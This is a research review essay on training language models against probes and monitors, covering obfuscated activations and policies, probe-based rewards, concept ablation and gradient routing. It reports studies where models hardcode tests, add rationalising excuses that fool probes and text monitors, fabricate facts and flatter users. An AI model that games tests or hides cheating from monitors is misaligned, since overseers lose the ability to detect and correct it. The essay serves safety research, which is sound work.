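*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, studies cheating in code rather than lies in conversation. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learns to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning and discovers that it can pass by hardcoding the tests, which means writing a program that returns the right answers only for the inputs tested. Deception probes trained on other kinds of data provide the penalty. The essay calls the environment realistic and the cheating natural, but Wong and colleagues list the study among those that used prompting, fine-tuning or length penalties to get the cheating started.

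Training in such an environment can end in four ways. Suppose the task is to add up the digits of a number, and the tests use 123 and 405.

- **Honest.** The model writes a program that adds up the digits of any number, or admits that it couldn't.
- **Openly deceptive.** It writes a program that returns 6 for 123 and 9 for 405, presents this as a solution, and the probe registers deception.
- **Obfuscated activations.** It writes the same false claim and the same program, but its activations have changed and the probe no longer responds.
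- **Obfuscated policy.** It changes what it writes, for instance by adding an argument that the task covers only known inputs and that a lookup table is the safest design. The probe doesn't respond to this version.

To tell the two kinds of obfuscation apart, researchers can run the old probe on the same text in both the trained model and the original one. Let s(y) be the probe's reading of a deceptive text y in the trained model, s₀(y) its reading in the original model, and c the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Then

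$$\text{obfuscated activations: } s(y) < c \le s_0(y)$$

$$\text{obfuscated policy: } s(y) < c \ \text{ and } \ s_0(y) < c$$

With obfuscated activations, the probe would have flagged the same text if it had read the original model's activations. With an obfuscated policy, the probe would have missed the text even in the original model, and training has taught the model to write more text like it. Wong and colleagues make much the same comparison, using the names "representation evasion" and "semantic evasion". A single model can do both, as theirs did.

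Rationalised cheating of this kind can also fool monitors that read text. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's deception team built a model that hardcodes a test and then argues that no general solution is needed. A small Llama model accepted the result, even though its instructions told it to look for hardcoding.

Wong and colleagues saw something similar in training when they used a large language model to monitor the code and penalised the cheating it detected. Blocks of explanation after the code appeared in 5% of cheats without the monitor and 29% with it. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21% of cheats. Both features made the monitor slightly more likely to miss a cheat.

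### How the two penalties decide the outcome

According to the essay's summary of the Atlas, training produces honest policies when the detector penalty and the KL penalty are both high enough. The formula for the best trade-off helps explain why both penalties matter.

Suppose the starting model makes an honest attempt 90% of the time, hardcodes openly 9.9% of the time, and hardcodes with a convincing excuse 0.1% of the time. As in the earlier example of undetected cheats, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average and cheating earns 1. The detector penalty subtracts 1 from open hardcoding but nothing from hardcoding with an excuse. These invented numbers produce three of the four outcomes.

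| | Weak KL penalty (β = 0.05) | Stronger KL penalty (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| No detector penalty | 99% openly deceptive | 68% openly deceptive, 31% honest |
| Detector penalty of 1 | 99% obfuscated policy | 96% honest |

Without the detector penalty, the model learns to cheat openly, because open cheating earns a high reward and the starting model already does it fairly often. The detector penalty rules out open cheating, and the strength of the KL penalty then determines whether the model becomes honest or learns to cheat with an excuse. Cheating with an excuse still earns more reward than honesty, but the starting model very rarely does it. A strong KL penalty outweighs the extra reward from adopting such a rare behaviour, so the model becomes honest. If the KL penalty is weak, the model learns to use the excuse, and the developers can no longer see the cheating.

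The detector penalty therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, and the KL penalty has to be strong enough to keep the model from moving to rare behaviour that the probe doesn't detect. Raising the KL penalty alone isn't enough, and if it is very high, the model learns little, including about how to solve the problems.

Obfuscated activations don't appear in the table because they depend on how the model represents a text as well as on which text it writes. Those representations can drift even without direct pressure from the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a result from the Atlas in which the probe's average out-of-domain AUROC across four models fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, after reinforcement learning that never used the probe. The standard deviation was 0.261, so the models differed widely.

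The same drift may explain why a probe fails after training against it, and the FAR.AI team favours this explanation. Their paper, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, reports "a surprising lack of optimization against probes" in this kind of reinforcement learning. The team argues that a model's existing representations are too useful to replace easily, and that ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs.

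Wong and colleagues disagree, and conclude from their runs that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to shift its representations. The two views could be reconciled if a model rewarded for cheating comes to treat it as normal, and then no longer represents it as deceptive. This would fit their finding that the activations shifted only after cheating had become common. It fits less well with their runs on new random seeds, in which a specialised probe kept cheating down but its readings still drifted.

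The KL penalty offers only indirect protection here. It measures changes in the model's output probabilities, so in principle the activations could change a great deal without increasing the penalty. In practice it probably limits those changes somewhat, because the same weights produce both the activations and the outputs.

### What a newly fitted probe could still catch

Obfuscated activations are the easier kind to recover from, because a new probe can find the information if it has only moved, as in the two-number example.

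In an extreme example from Jayabahu, a language model is told a secret bit, 0 or 1, and rewarded for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training, one model lied to the rival in every trial tested. A probe for the true bit, fitted only on conversations with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

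The first probe failed because its training data were ambiguous. With allies, the true bit and the model's intended answer are always the same, so a probe can learn to read either. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that reads the intended answer gets almost every case backwards. A score below chance, such as the Atlas's 0.376, therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the same ambiguity caused the Atlas's result.

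This recovery needed labelled examples of the model lying, which developers may not have for a model they haven't caught lying. The secret bit also appeared in the prompt, so the new probe may have read a leftover copy of it. Without examples of lies, a newly fitted probe can do worse than an old one. On one version of the game, a probe fitted to that version's ally conversations scored 0.080 on rivals, while an older probe fitted to a different version scored 0.986, although both had been perfectly accurate on allies.

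An obfuscated policy is harder to catch because the original probe already missed that kind of text. A new probe fitted to the same examples would probably miss it too. Developers would need examples of rationalised cheating, or at least a different threshold. In Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive model, almost all the lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms.

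Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that probes matched to particular types of deception could do considerably better than a single general probe. The best general probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108. They also found that probes built from contrasting instructions, such as to be honest or to deceive, mainly detect the intent to deceive. A model that has learned to treat hardcoding as legitimate may have no such intent, in which case a probe for hardcoding itself would be better.

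### Larger models and longer training

Experiments that deliberately trained models to evade monitors don't show how often ordinary training would lead models to evade them. The settings that favoured honesty in FAR.AI's studies may also be difficult to maintain for frontier models.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90% on the relevant data. They could reach this rate because they trained their detector on the same kind of conversation they later applied it to. Real lies vary more, and the Atlas's probes were applied to code after being trained on other data.

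The effect of model size is unclear. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no consistent trend, though all three were mostly honest when the true positive rate was above 90%. Detectors improved with size, from an AUROC of 0.981 on the smallest model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion parameters, which Cundy and Gleave tested without training it further. But larger models learn from fewer examples, so they may need fewer undetected lies to learn what the detector misses. A result from the more capable reward model supports this concern. The policy trained with it became honest only above a true positive rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model.

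To save money, Cundy and Gleave tried treating every flagged answer as a lie without checking it. This saved 48,600 checks in a typical set-up and worked about as well as checking when the detector's true positive rate was between 80% and 90%. Above 90%, lying increased again. They suspect that the many truthful answers wrongly flagged as lies helped the reward model learn what the detector responds to. The result is preliminary, and much of it comes from a single run.

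Longer training makes the KL penalty especially hard to keep, and some developers of reasoning models have dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system, argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for prolonged training but periodically resets it to measure distance from a recent version of the model.

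Resetting the reference model weakens the protection even if β never changes. In the coding example, a penalty with β = 0.2 gave 96% honest attempts. If the developers make that model the new reference and train again with the same rewards, the honest share falls to 69%. It falls to 10% after a third round and below 1% after a fourth, when almost all the other attempts are cheating with an excuse. Four rounds at β = 0.2 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05, because each round multiplies the odds of cheating with an excuse, relative to an honest attempt, by the same factor.

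Real runs would differ, because a model that gets better at the problems gets more reward from honest attempts and has less to gain from cheating. Even without resets, a KL penalty does not guarantee that a model won't reward hack. Wong and colleagues used one in all their runs, which lasted only 400 steps on the coding task, and most of the runs that trained against their main probe still ended in reward hacking.

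## Rewarding a model for what its features show

A probe can also supply a positive reward for qualities that take too much work to check from outside the model. A computer can tell within seconds whether a program passes its tests, but somebody has to look up every claim in a page-long biography to find out whether they are all true. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of such judgments for a single update. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting them from the model's own activations. Earlier research suggests that a language model can represent whether a claim is well founded even when it can't put this into words. Developers could pay for careful labels once, train a probe to predict them, and use the probe for the rest of training.

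The usual substitute for expensive checks is a reward model, often a whole language model. It can fit people's ratings in many ways, and the model being trained can exploit its errors. Prasad and colleagues expect a probe to have fewer such flaws because it is small and uses features that the model already has. But small probes also miss things, as Cundy and Gleave's lie detector did.

Goodfire's own account of the work, *Features as Rewards*, offers some guesses about why a model might make claims even if it already represents them as doubtful. The model may not reliably identify when a task calls for facts rather than fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded fluent guessing. The part of the network that checks facts may also be poorly connected to the part that generates text.

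The approach adds little when the output is easy to check. In the forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a probe detected cheating almost perfectly on held-out data. But the cheat was a value copied straight from the prompt, which a reader or a simple text search could spot immediately.

### Training Gemma to correct itself

Prasad and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Their questions came from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 training questions that call for long, factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. They kept 999 more for testing.

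Gemma first answered each training question four times so that the claims in its answers could be labelled. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims and searched the web twice for evidence on each. It labelled 65% of them as supported and 23% as unsupported. The rest had too little evidence or got conflicting verdicts.

Gemma then got its 1.1 million unsupported claims back, with a note that a grader had flagged them. For each claim, it chose to maintain, retract or correct it and wrote a short reply to insert after it. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew it.

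The researchers trained four probes on the original model's activations. Two form the monitor. One of these marks where each claim starts and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. The remaining two probes supply the reward by estimating whether Gemini would accept a correction or a retraction.

In each round of training, the policy answers new questions and the monitor picks out claims that it rates at least 70% likely to be false. The policy writes 32 replies to each selected claim. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads every reply, and the matching probe converts the copy's activations into a score s₀ between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a few special cases, the rewards are

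$$r_{\text{correct}} = \operatorname{clip}(s_0), \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65 \cdot \operatorname{clip}(s_0 - \lambda)$$

where clip keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. The original Gemma also judges the text of each reply. Unreadable replies get −0.2, and vague ones get nothing.

Retractions are discounted because they are easier to write than corrections. With λ at zero, a correction with a score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.9, while a retraction with the same score receives 0.585. The training program raises λ when retractions exceed 40% of the replies and lowers it when they fall below that. This had not yet balanced the two after 60 steps, when the policy was properly retracting about half of the false claims that the monitor had caught but correcting under 3% of them. By the end of training, after 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

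### What the 58% consists of

The system reduced hallucinations, meaning false claims, by 58%. Gemini found an average of 17.5 false claims per answer from the untrained model, out of about 64 claims. With the full system, the equivalent of 7.4 remained.

The full system pairs the trained policy with a monitor that scans each answer as the policy writes it. Wherever the monitor flags a claim, the policy inserts a correction or retraction. For the headline figure, the policy wrote 32 candidate replies for each flagged claim. The system identified the most common type of reply, such as a retraction, and used the one of that type that the probe rated highest.

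The table breaks down the reduction for four set-ups, calculated from Prasad and colleagues' full published results. Each figure is a percentage of the untrained model's false claims.

| Set-up | Fewer false claims from the policy itself | Fewer later false claims once replies are in the text | False claims resolved by the replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with the monitor | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
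| Trained policy, replies kept out of the text | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained policy with the monitor | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| Trained policy with the monitor, best of 32 replies | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

Someone who downloaded the trained model and ran it without the monitor would get only the 10% reduction. Even that is a side effect, because training rewarded the model for its replies to flagged claims, not for its original answers.

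The largest part of the 58% reduction comes from putting the replies in the text. Once an answer contains a correction, the model stops building on that mistake and seems to become more careful generally. The untrained model benefits from this too. (Goodfire puts its share at 24.9%, slightly below the 26% in the table.) With the same monitor, the untrained model leaves about 12.0 false claims per answer and the fully trained system 7.4, a further fall of 39%, which is a better measure of what the training achieved than 58%. Choosing among 32 replies adds only about one point.

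Training on the labels alone achieved less. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma directly on the examples used to train the reward probes, false claims fell by a total of 39% with the monitor, but the model itself made no fewer of them. They evaluated only one such run.

Without the monitor, the trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't get its results by saying less. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest drop was 2 points. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time.

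### What counts as a resolved claim

Retractions and corrections count equally toward the 58%. In the final system, the monitor caught 56% of the false claims. The policy corrected 22% of the caught claims, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Some corrections replace a false detail with a safer, more general statement. In one example, the policy cited a nonexistent study, "Weinberg et al. (2010)", and its correction said that numerous studies supported the point. Gemini accepted this as a fix.

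The monitor also wrongly flags about one true claim per answer. Before training, the model stood by such claims 29% to 44% of the time, depending on the run, but after training it almost never did. Maintaining a claim earned no reward, so the model apparently learned to back down whenever challenged. The 58% figure subtracts the true claims lost this way, but the habit could be a bigger problem with a less accurate monitor.

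Prasad and colleagues found that a retraction ruined the whole answer in about 3% of answers. In one example, the policy was asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case. It first corrected a mistake about the case and later denied knowing of any such case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said.

Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools. If it consistently misjudges some kinds of claim, the policy could learn those errors and still have them graded as correct. The researchers reduced this risk by checking more than 500 examples by hand.

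### The 90-fold saving

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064, compared with $3,818 for the probes, which gives the 90-fold saving. The Gemini figure assumes 32,768 replies per step and one web search per reply, at $35 per thousand searches. The probe figure covers renting 128 graphics processors for 12.43 hours.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the reward probes. Gemini produced these by grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions, again with web search. At the same price per search, that would cost about $23,000, which reduces the saving on a first run to roughly 13-fold. Fact-checking the original claims would have cost more still, but the monitor needs those labels regardless of the reward. Developers who reuse the probes in later runs would get closer to the full saving.

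The researchers point out that Gemini might also have been a better teacher and needed fewer steps. But their estimate for Gemini includes only the search fees.

An alternative that takes fewer resources is to ask Gemma to grade its own replies. One test compared ways to choose among 256 replies that the untrained model wrote to each flagged claim. A single reply resolved 17% of the false claims that the monitor had caught. Choosing by Gemma's written ratings raised this to 22%, and choosing by the probes raised it to 34%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's ratings made more false claims than before.

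This is good evidence that Gemma's activations contain information that its ratings don't. But the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of labels from Gemini, while Gemma was only given a prompt, so part of the gap may come from the probes' extra training.

### What the frozen copy rules out

The frozen copy is the main safeguard against obfuscation. The copy's weights never change, so the score s₀ depends only on the text of the reply. If the policy starts to represent false claims differently but writes the same text, the reward stays the same. The term ∇s in the earlier gradient formula is therefore zero.

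The policy can still learn to write text that the frozen copy misreads. Suppose it writes two replies to a false date. The reply with the right date scores 0.8, but the other scores 0.9 because it gives a wrong date that the original Gemma represents as more plausible. Training favours the second reply, even if the policy itself represents it as false. In the terms used for FAR.AI's coding study, the frozen copy removes the direct incentive for obfuscated activations but not for an obfuscated policy.

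This is a real danger. Some of Cundy and Gleave's policies evaded a detector on the original model in this way. In the coding runs by Wong and colleagues, cheating began with text that a frozen copy would also have misread.

Prasad and colleagues suggest passing a case to a more expensive checker whenever the probe's confidence is low. That would help with borderline replies, but not with false ones that the probe accepts with high confidence.

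### Whether the probe survived

Goodfire says the probe still works on the trained policy, which would let developers discard the frozen copy after training. To test this, the researchers used the probe to choose the best of 32 replies, first with the trained policy's activations and then with the original model's. The chosen replies resolved about 55% of the caught false claims in both cases.

However, a single reply from the trained policy already resolved about 52%, so selecting with a probe that had stopped working might have scored nearly as well. On the untrained model, the same selection method had raised the figure from 17% to 31%. The smaller gain after training could mean that the policy's replies had become more alike, or that the probe couldn't detect the remaining bad replies. Selection still increased the share of outright corrections from 17% to 23%, so it was probably still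 of some use.

The monitor was also about as good at spotting false claims after training. When the replies were left out of the text, it caught about 62% of false claims in the untrained model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's. Training never rewarded the policy for satisfying or evading these two probes, so this shows only that the relevant features remained after training for a different objective.

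The experiment shows that the policy's representations didn't drift much as a side effect of training. It can't establish Goodfire's conclusion that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations", because the policy earned no reward for changing its representations. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* says the method held up over billions of tokens. This fits the published settings, since 360 steps of 32,768 replies, at about 180 tokens per reply, come to 2.1 billion tokens. Prasad and colleagues, however, accept that further training might change the result.

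The researchers all work for Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method through its training platform. But they published detailed results, including several that make the main result less impressive. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment yet.

The closest comparison comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, to write short biographies. The reward depended on the number of facts as well as their accuracy, so the model could score higher by inventing details. A simple penalty based on a probe had no effect. An improved version reduced invention by only 9 percentage points, whereas the best language-model judge reduced it by 86. The probe detected 68% of false claims in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

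This wasn't a replication, because the model was different and the probe read the policy's own activations. The reward also differed, which may matter more. Wong and colleagues' model gained reward from making things up, while nothing in Goodfire's set-up directly rewarded false claims. Goodfire's success is therefore weak evidence about how the method would work on tasks where the main reward favors what the probe penalizes.

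### The reward-hacking experiment

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* cites an experiment of this harder kind, *Steering RL Training*, to support using probes as rewards. In that earlier study, a probe penalty eliminated cheating on programming problems. The citing paper describes the probe as very effective against reward hacking, with only a minor loss of accuracy.

Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers, so it learned the behaviour almost entirely during training, usually within 80 to 100 steps. The probe was a linear classifier on one layer, with an AUROC of 0.99 before training. In each of the three penalty runs, the model cheated at most three times in about 51,000 attempts.

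The probe worked less well when it was used to discard suspicious attempts instead of penalising them. One of three such runs ended in reward hacking. In that run, the filter had begun to discard more than half of all attempts, so the few cheats that got through had a large influence on each update.

The claim about accuracy holds for the successful runs, where the model didn't learn to cheat and the monitors' accuracy fell slightly or rose. In runs that ended in reward hacking, accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end, whether the monitor was a probe or a language model. There were too few runs to tell whether evasion caused the drop. In the failed filter run, the model's later answers had more code comments, some of which misdescribed the code.

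The less encouraging follow-up by Wong and colleagues also tested penalties of different sizes. Larger penalties, relative to the rest of the reward, reduced cheating more but also shifted the model's activations more. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Filtering did not shift the activations, but the model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe misclassified. Like the frozen copy, filtering is better at keeping the model's representations intact than at preventing it from changing its wording to evade the probe.

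Making the problems easier to solve honestly also reduced reward hacking. Without any monitor, all runs on the hardest set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set.

Wong and colleagues had more success in a medical chat task where patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with the doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient. A simple probe penalty didn't reduce flattery. When they used a more sensitive threshold, easier questions and filtering instead of penalties, flattering answers fell by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, while accuracy fell by about 1 point.

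In that task, a correct diagnosis got a higher reward than flattery, while invented facts could raise a biography's score. The difference in results fits Nanda's argument that fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning good behaviour. But the two tasks used different probes and data, so comparing them isn't a clean test of the argument.

In their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Wong and colleagues reported that better monitors reduced reward hacking from 70–100% to 0% in the medical and biography tasks. In a later version, they claim only that some interventions reduced it to its level before training, and they add that no method fully prevented it without some loss of performance.

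### Rewards for single steps of reasoning

Internal readings might also show which part of a long answer deserves credit. Most reinforcement learning on reasoning gives one reward at the end, so a good step in a failed solution gets the same score as the mistake that ruined it. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for activations that track progress during a solution.

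They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would solve a problem. The probe worked about as well when they removed all but 1% or fewer of its inputs. Xu and colleagues call the remaining units "value neurons". A second group, which they call "dopamine neurons" after the brain's reward signals, tracks changes in the expected chance of success:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

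Here V(sₜ) is the chance of success after paragraph t, estimated by having the model finish the solution many times, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, a paragraph that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.8 has a δ of 0.5, and a mistake that lowers it back to 0.3 has a δ of −0.5.

The value neurons seem to matter for reasoning. When the researchers switched off value neurons making up 1% of the units in one early layer, a model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75% to 37%, but recall of facts was largely unaffected. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units barely changed the mathematics score. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons they chose may simply have unusually large activations.

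They used the readings to estimate confidence and to guide a search among possible next steps, not to train the model. As a training reward, the readings could provide feedback on every paragraph without the need to finish each solution many times. But the probes learn what counts as success from the grader. If the grader accepts altered tests, a step towards altering them would raise the expected chance of success, and the probes could learn to reward it.

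## Choosing what a model learns from its data

A training example usually teaches a model several things. If a text solves arithmetic problems in pirate slang, training on it makes a model better at arithmetic and more likely to talk like a pirate. Some of these extra lessons are dangerous. Fine-tuning a model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The loss doesn't distinguish between learning to do this particular bad thing in this particular setting and learning to be an assistant that does bad things, because the examples fit both equally well.

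Goodfire argues that developers now guess which unintended lessons a model will learn from their data, then add enough varied data to outweigh them. This is expensive, and it fails whenever the guess is wrong. The approach is even harder to use in reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during the run and nobody can read them beforehand.

Some newer methods use interpretability to choose what a model learns from its training data. Most never reward the model for a low reading on the interpretability tool, so they optimize against the tool less directly than a probe penalty does.

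### Splitting a gradient into features

In its essay on intentional design, Goodfire uses the pirate text to show how a developer could see the lessons in a single example. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at each token, or word piece. A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of labelled features, each with its own direction. The program then scores every feature:

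$$s_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{f,t}\,(d_f \cdot g_t)$$

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the gradient at token t, d is the feature's direction, and z is how active the feature is at that token. If the score is far from zero, training on the text would change how strongly the model uses the feature, and the sign shows whether the model would use it more or less.

For the pirate text, the list included mathematics and pirate speech, as expected. It also included encouraging language and "transitional phrases beginning with So", which have little to do with either. The method always gives a score of zero to features that are inactive throughout the text, so it misses any that the update would make active later. Goodfire calls the technique somewhat hacky.

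With such a list, a developer could write "stop talking like a pirate", and a program could find the matching features and remove their part of the update. Goodfire also imagines using a language model to check every example against written principles and select what the model being trained should learn from it.

The obvious way to drop a lesson is to delete its direction from the gradient. If d has length 1, the program replaces g with g − (g·d)d. Goodfire reports that this fails because the model finds another way to express the same thing. The earlier example with two activations (h₁, h₂) shows how. Suppose the strength of the model's pirate accent is h₁ + h₂, the tool has labelled only h₁ as pirate speech, and the text calls for a strength of 2:

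$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 - 2)^2$$

Starting from (0, 0) with steps of size 0.5, ordinary training reaches (1, 1) in one step. If the program deletes the first component of every gradient, the activation moves to (0, 1), then (0, 1.5), then (0, 1.75), and converges to (0, 2). The model has learned the full accent, but the tool that reads h₁ still shows zero. Deleting the direction from the gradient has therefore produced obfuscation, even though training never penalized the tool's reading.

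Goodfire says that better algorithms exist and that training hasn't bypassed them in its experiments so far, but the essay gives no measurements for the pirate example. Goodfire also concedes that a developer could solve such a simple case in other ways, such as generating mathematics solutions without the slang.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Goodfire's principle for designing these algorithms is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients). An intervention fights backprop when it is meant to stop a model from learning something the model needs to fit the data.

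Nanda supports the principle with the same argument he makes about training against a tool in general. If the model can also fit the data by learning an acceptable lesson, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that lesson is to learn.

His evidence is concept ablation fine-tuning, which he helped develop. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. The researchers first use interpretability tools to find directions that correspond to unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the program removes whatever part of the activations lies along each direction v:

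$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

During fine-tuning, the researchers remove the concept's directions, so later layers never receive the concept and the model can't use it to lower the loss. After fine-tuning, they run the model without removing the directions.

In the two-number example, this has the same result as deleting the gradient. Later layers receive only h₂, the loss becomes ½(h₂ − 2)², and the activation again ends at (0, 2). Whether that is a success depends on what h₂ represents. Fitting the pirate text requires pirate speech, so h₂ can only be another version of the accent. With emergent misalignment, h₁ might be general malice and h₂ the habit of making one specific kind of mistake. The training examples require only the habit, so the model can fit them without becoming malicious.

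In the main test, which used emergent misalignment, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the fine-tuning data. The model did about as well on the fine-tuning task as it would have without the method. Nanda describes the result more modestly, saying the approach works to some extent. The model still learns the narrow bad behaviour, because the fine-tuning examples demonstrate it.

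The method doesn't reward the model for hiding a concept, but it can still lead training to move one. If the narrow lesson were hard to learn, training might rebuild the general concept along a direction the researchers hadn't removed, and the old label would then be wrong. Fitting new probes to the finished model would show whether this had happened, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

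### Giving each lesson its own weights

Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from each kind of training example. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) give each kind of example a mask that blocks the gradient in some parts of the network and lets it through in others. The network still processes every example normally. A commenter suggested a similar scheme to Byrnes for separating beliefs from desires. Developers can later delete the part of the network that learned something unwanted.

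The masks usually depend on labels for the data, though a probe could supply those labels. The method also makes the network easier to interpret, since people know from the start what some of its parts are for.

In the clearest demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They let the digits 0 to 4 update only the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only the other 16. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the second half alone. It could reproduce 5 to 9, but it drew almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This is direct evidence that the second half held little information about 0 to 4, because the new decoder could have used any trace of them. However, the network was tiny and every digit was correctly labeled.

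Labels don't have to be complete. One experiment routed a single word, "California", to one number in the activations of a language model with 303 million parameters. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, and raising it made the model write about California.

In what Cloud and colleagues call absorption, the labelled examples first build a feature in the assigned part of the network. That feature then reduces the model's errors on related unlabelled examples. Smaller errors produce smaller updates, so the rest of the network learns less about the subject.

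The effect was similar in a larger model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, deleted the assigned region, and briefly retrained the model on data that included two virology texts. Its loss on other virology texts was still 0.182 higher than before, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web pages. Excluding the 20 words from the calculation only lowered the virology increase to 0.171, so the deletion had affected more than the model's predictions of those words.

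Absorption is the main reason to route labelled examples instead of discarding them. If a classifier finds 80% of the bad examples and a filter removes them, the whole network still trains on the other 20%. With routing, much of what the network learns from that 20% should end up in the part that developers later delete.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a model's learning from unlabelled text remains after deletion. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of it. That is a leak of 0.7% of the unlabelled text, whereas filtering would by definition let all of it through.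 The leak became smaller as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using a reserved area made up of about 3% of the attention heads (the parts that carry information between words) and under 2% of the other units. To check whether this had only suppressed the knowledge, they fine-tuned the model on biology and counted the steps until it matched a model that had learned the subject normally.

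| How the researchers removed biology | Steps needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Conventional unlearning after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Gradient routing | 350 |

Routing required about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues used models far smaller than commercial ones and measured only how well the models predicted text, so the trend with size may not continue.

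### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Routing can also change how a monitor influences reinforcement learning. Cloud and colleagues tested this in a five-by-five grid where a policy could walk to a diamond, which they wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. They could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the policy could detect which squares they were watching. With an ordinary penalty, the policy avoided ghosts they could see but still went to nearby ghosts they couldn't. With routing, the diamond and the ghost trained different parts of the network, so they could use the diamond part alone. Labels for 5% of the squares then worked about as well as six times as many labels did with the other methods.

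*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. Its method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to a model, called "forget" and "retain", and freezes the rest. If a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, the update changes only the forget neurons, at double strength. All other attempts update both sets. The monitor never changes the reward. After training, the developers delete the forget neurons. They also train the retain neurons alone on separate tasks with no way to cheat, so that the model still works after the deletion.

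The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine some numbers to reach a target, and it submitted both its solution and the code that checked the solution. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by removing the rule against reusing numbers, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every replaced check but no instances of the other two kinds of cheating.

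| Training method | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Most, mainly by replacing the test |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26%, by removing the rule |
| Extra neurons without routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | Up to 38%, by replacing the test |
| GRAFT after deletion | Almost none |

With the penalty, the monitor would have detected no cheating. After GRAFT, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible.

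Surprisingly, GRAFT also prevented cheats the monitor couldn't see, even though those attempts still earned full reward and updated the retain neurons. The most likely explanation in this experiment is that the model earned no extra reward by switching to them. Under a penalty, a visible cheat might earn 0 points and a hidden one 1 point, so the model gains a point by switching. With GRAFT, both earn 1 point. The model had already learned the visible cheat, and the hidden ones never became common.

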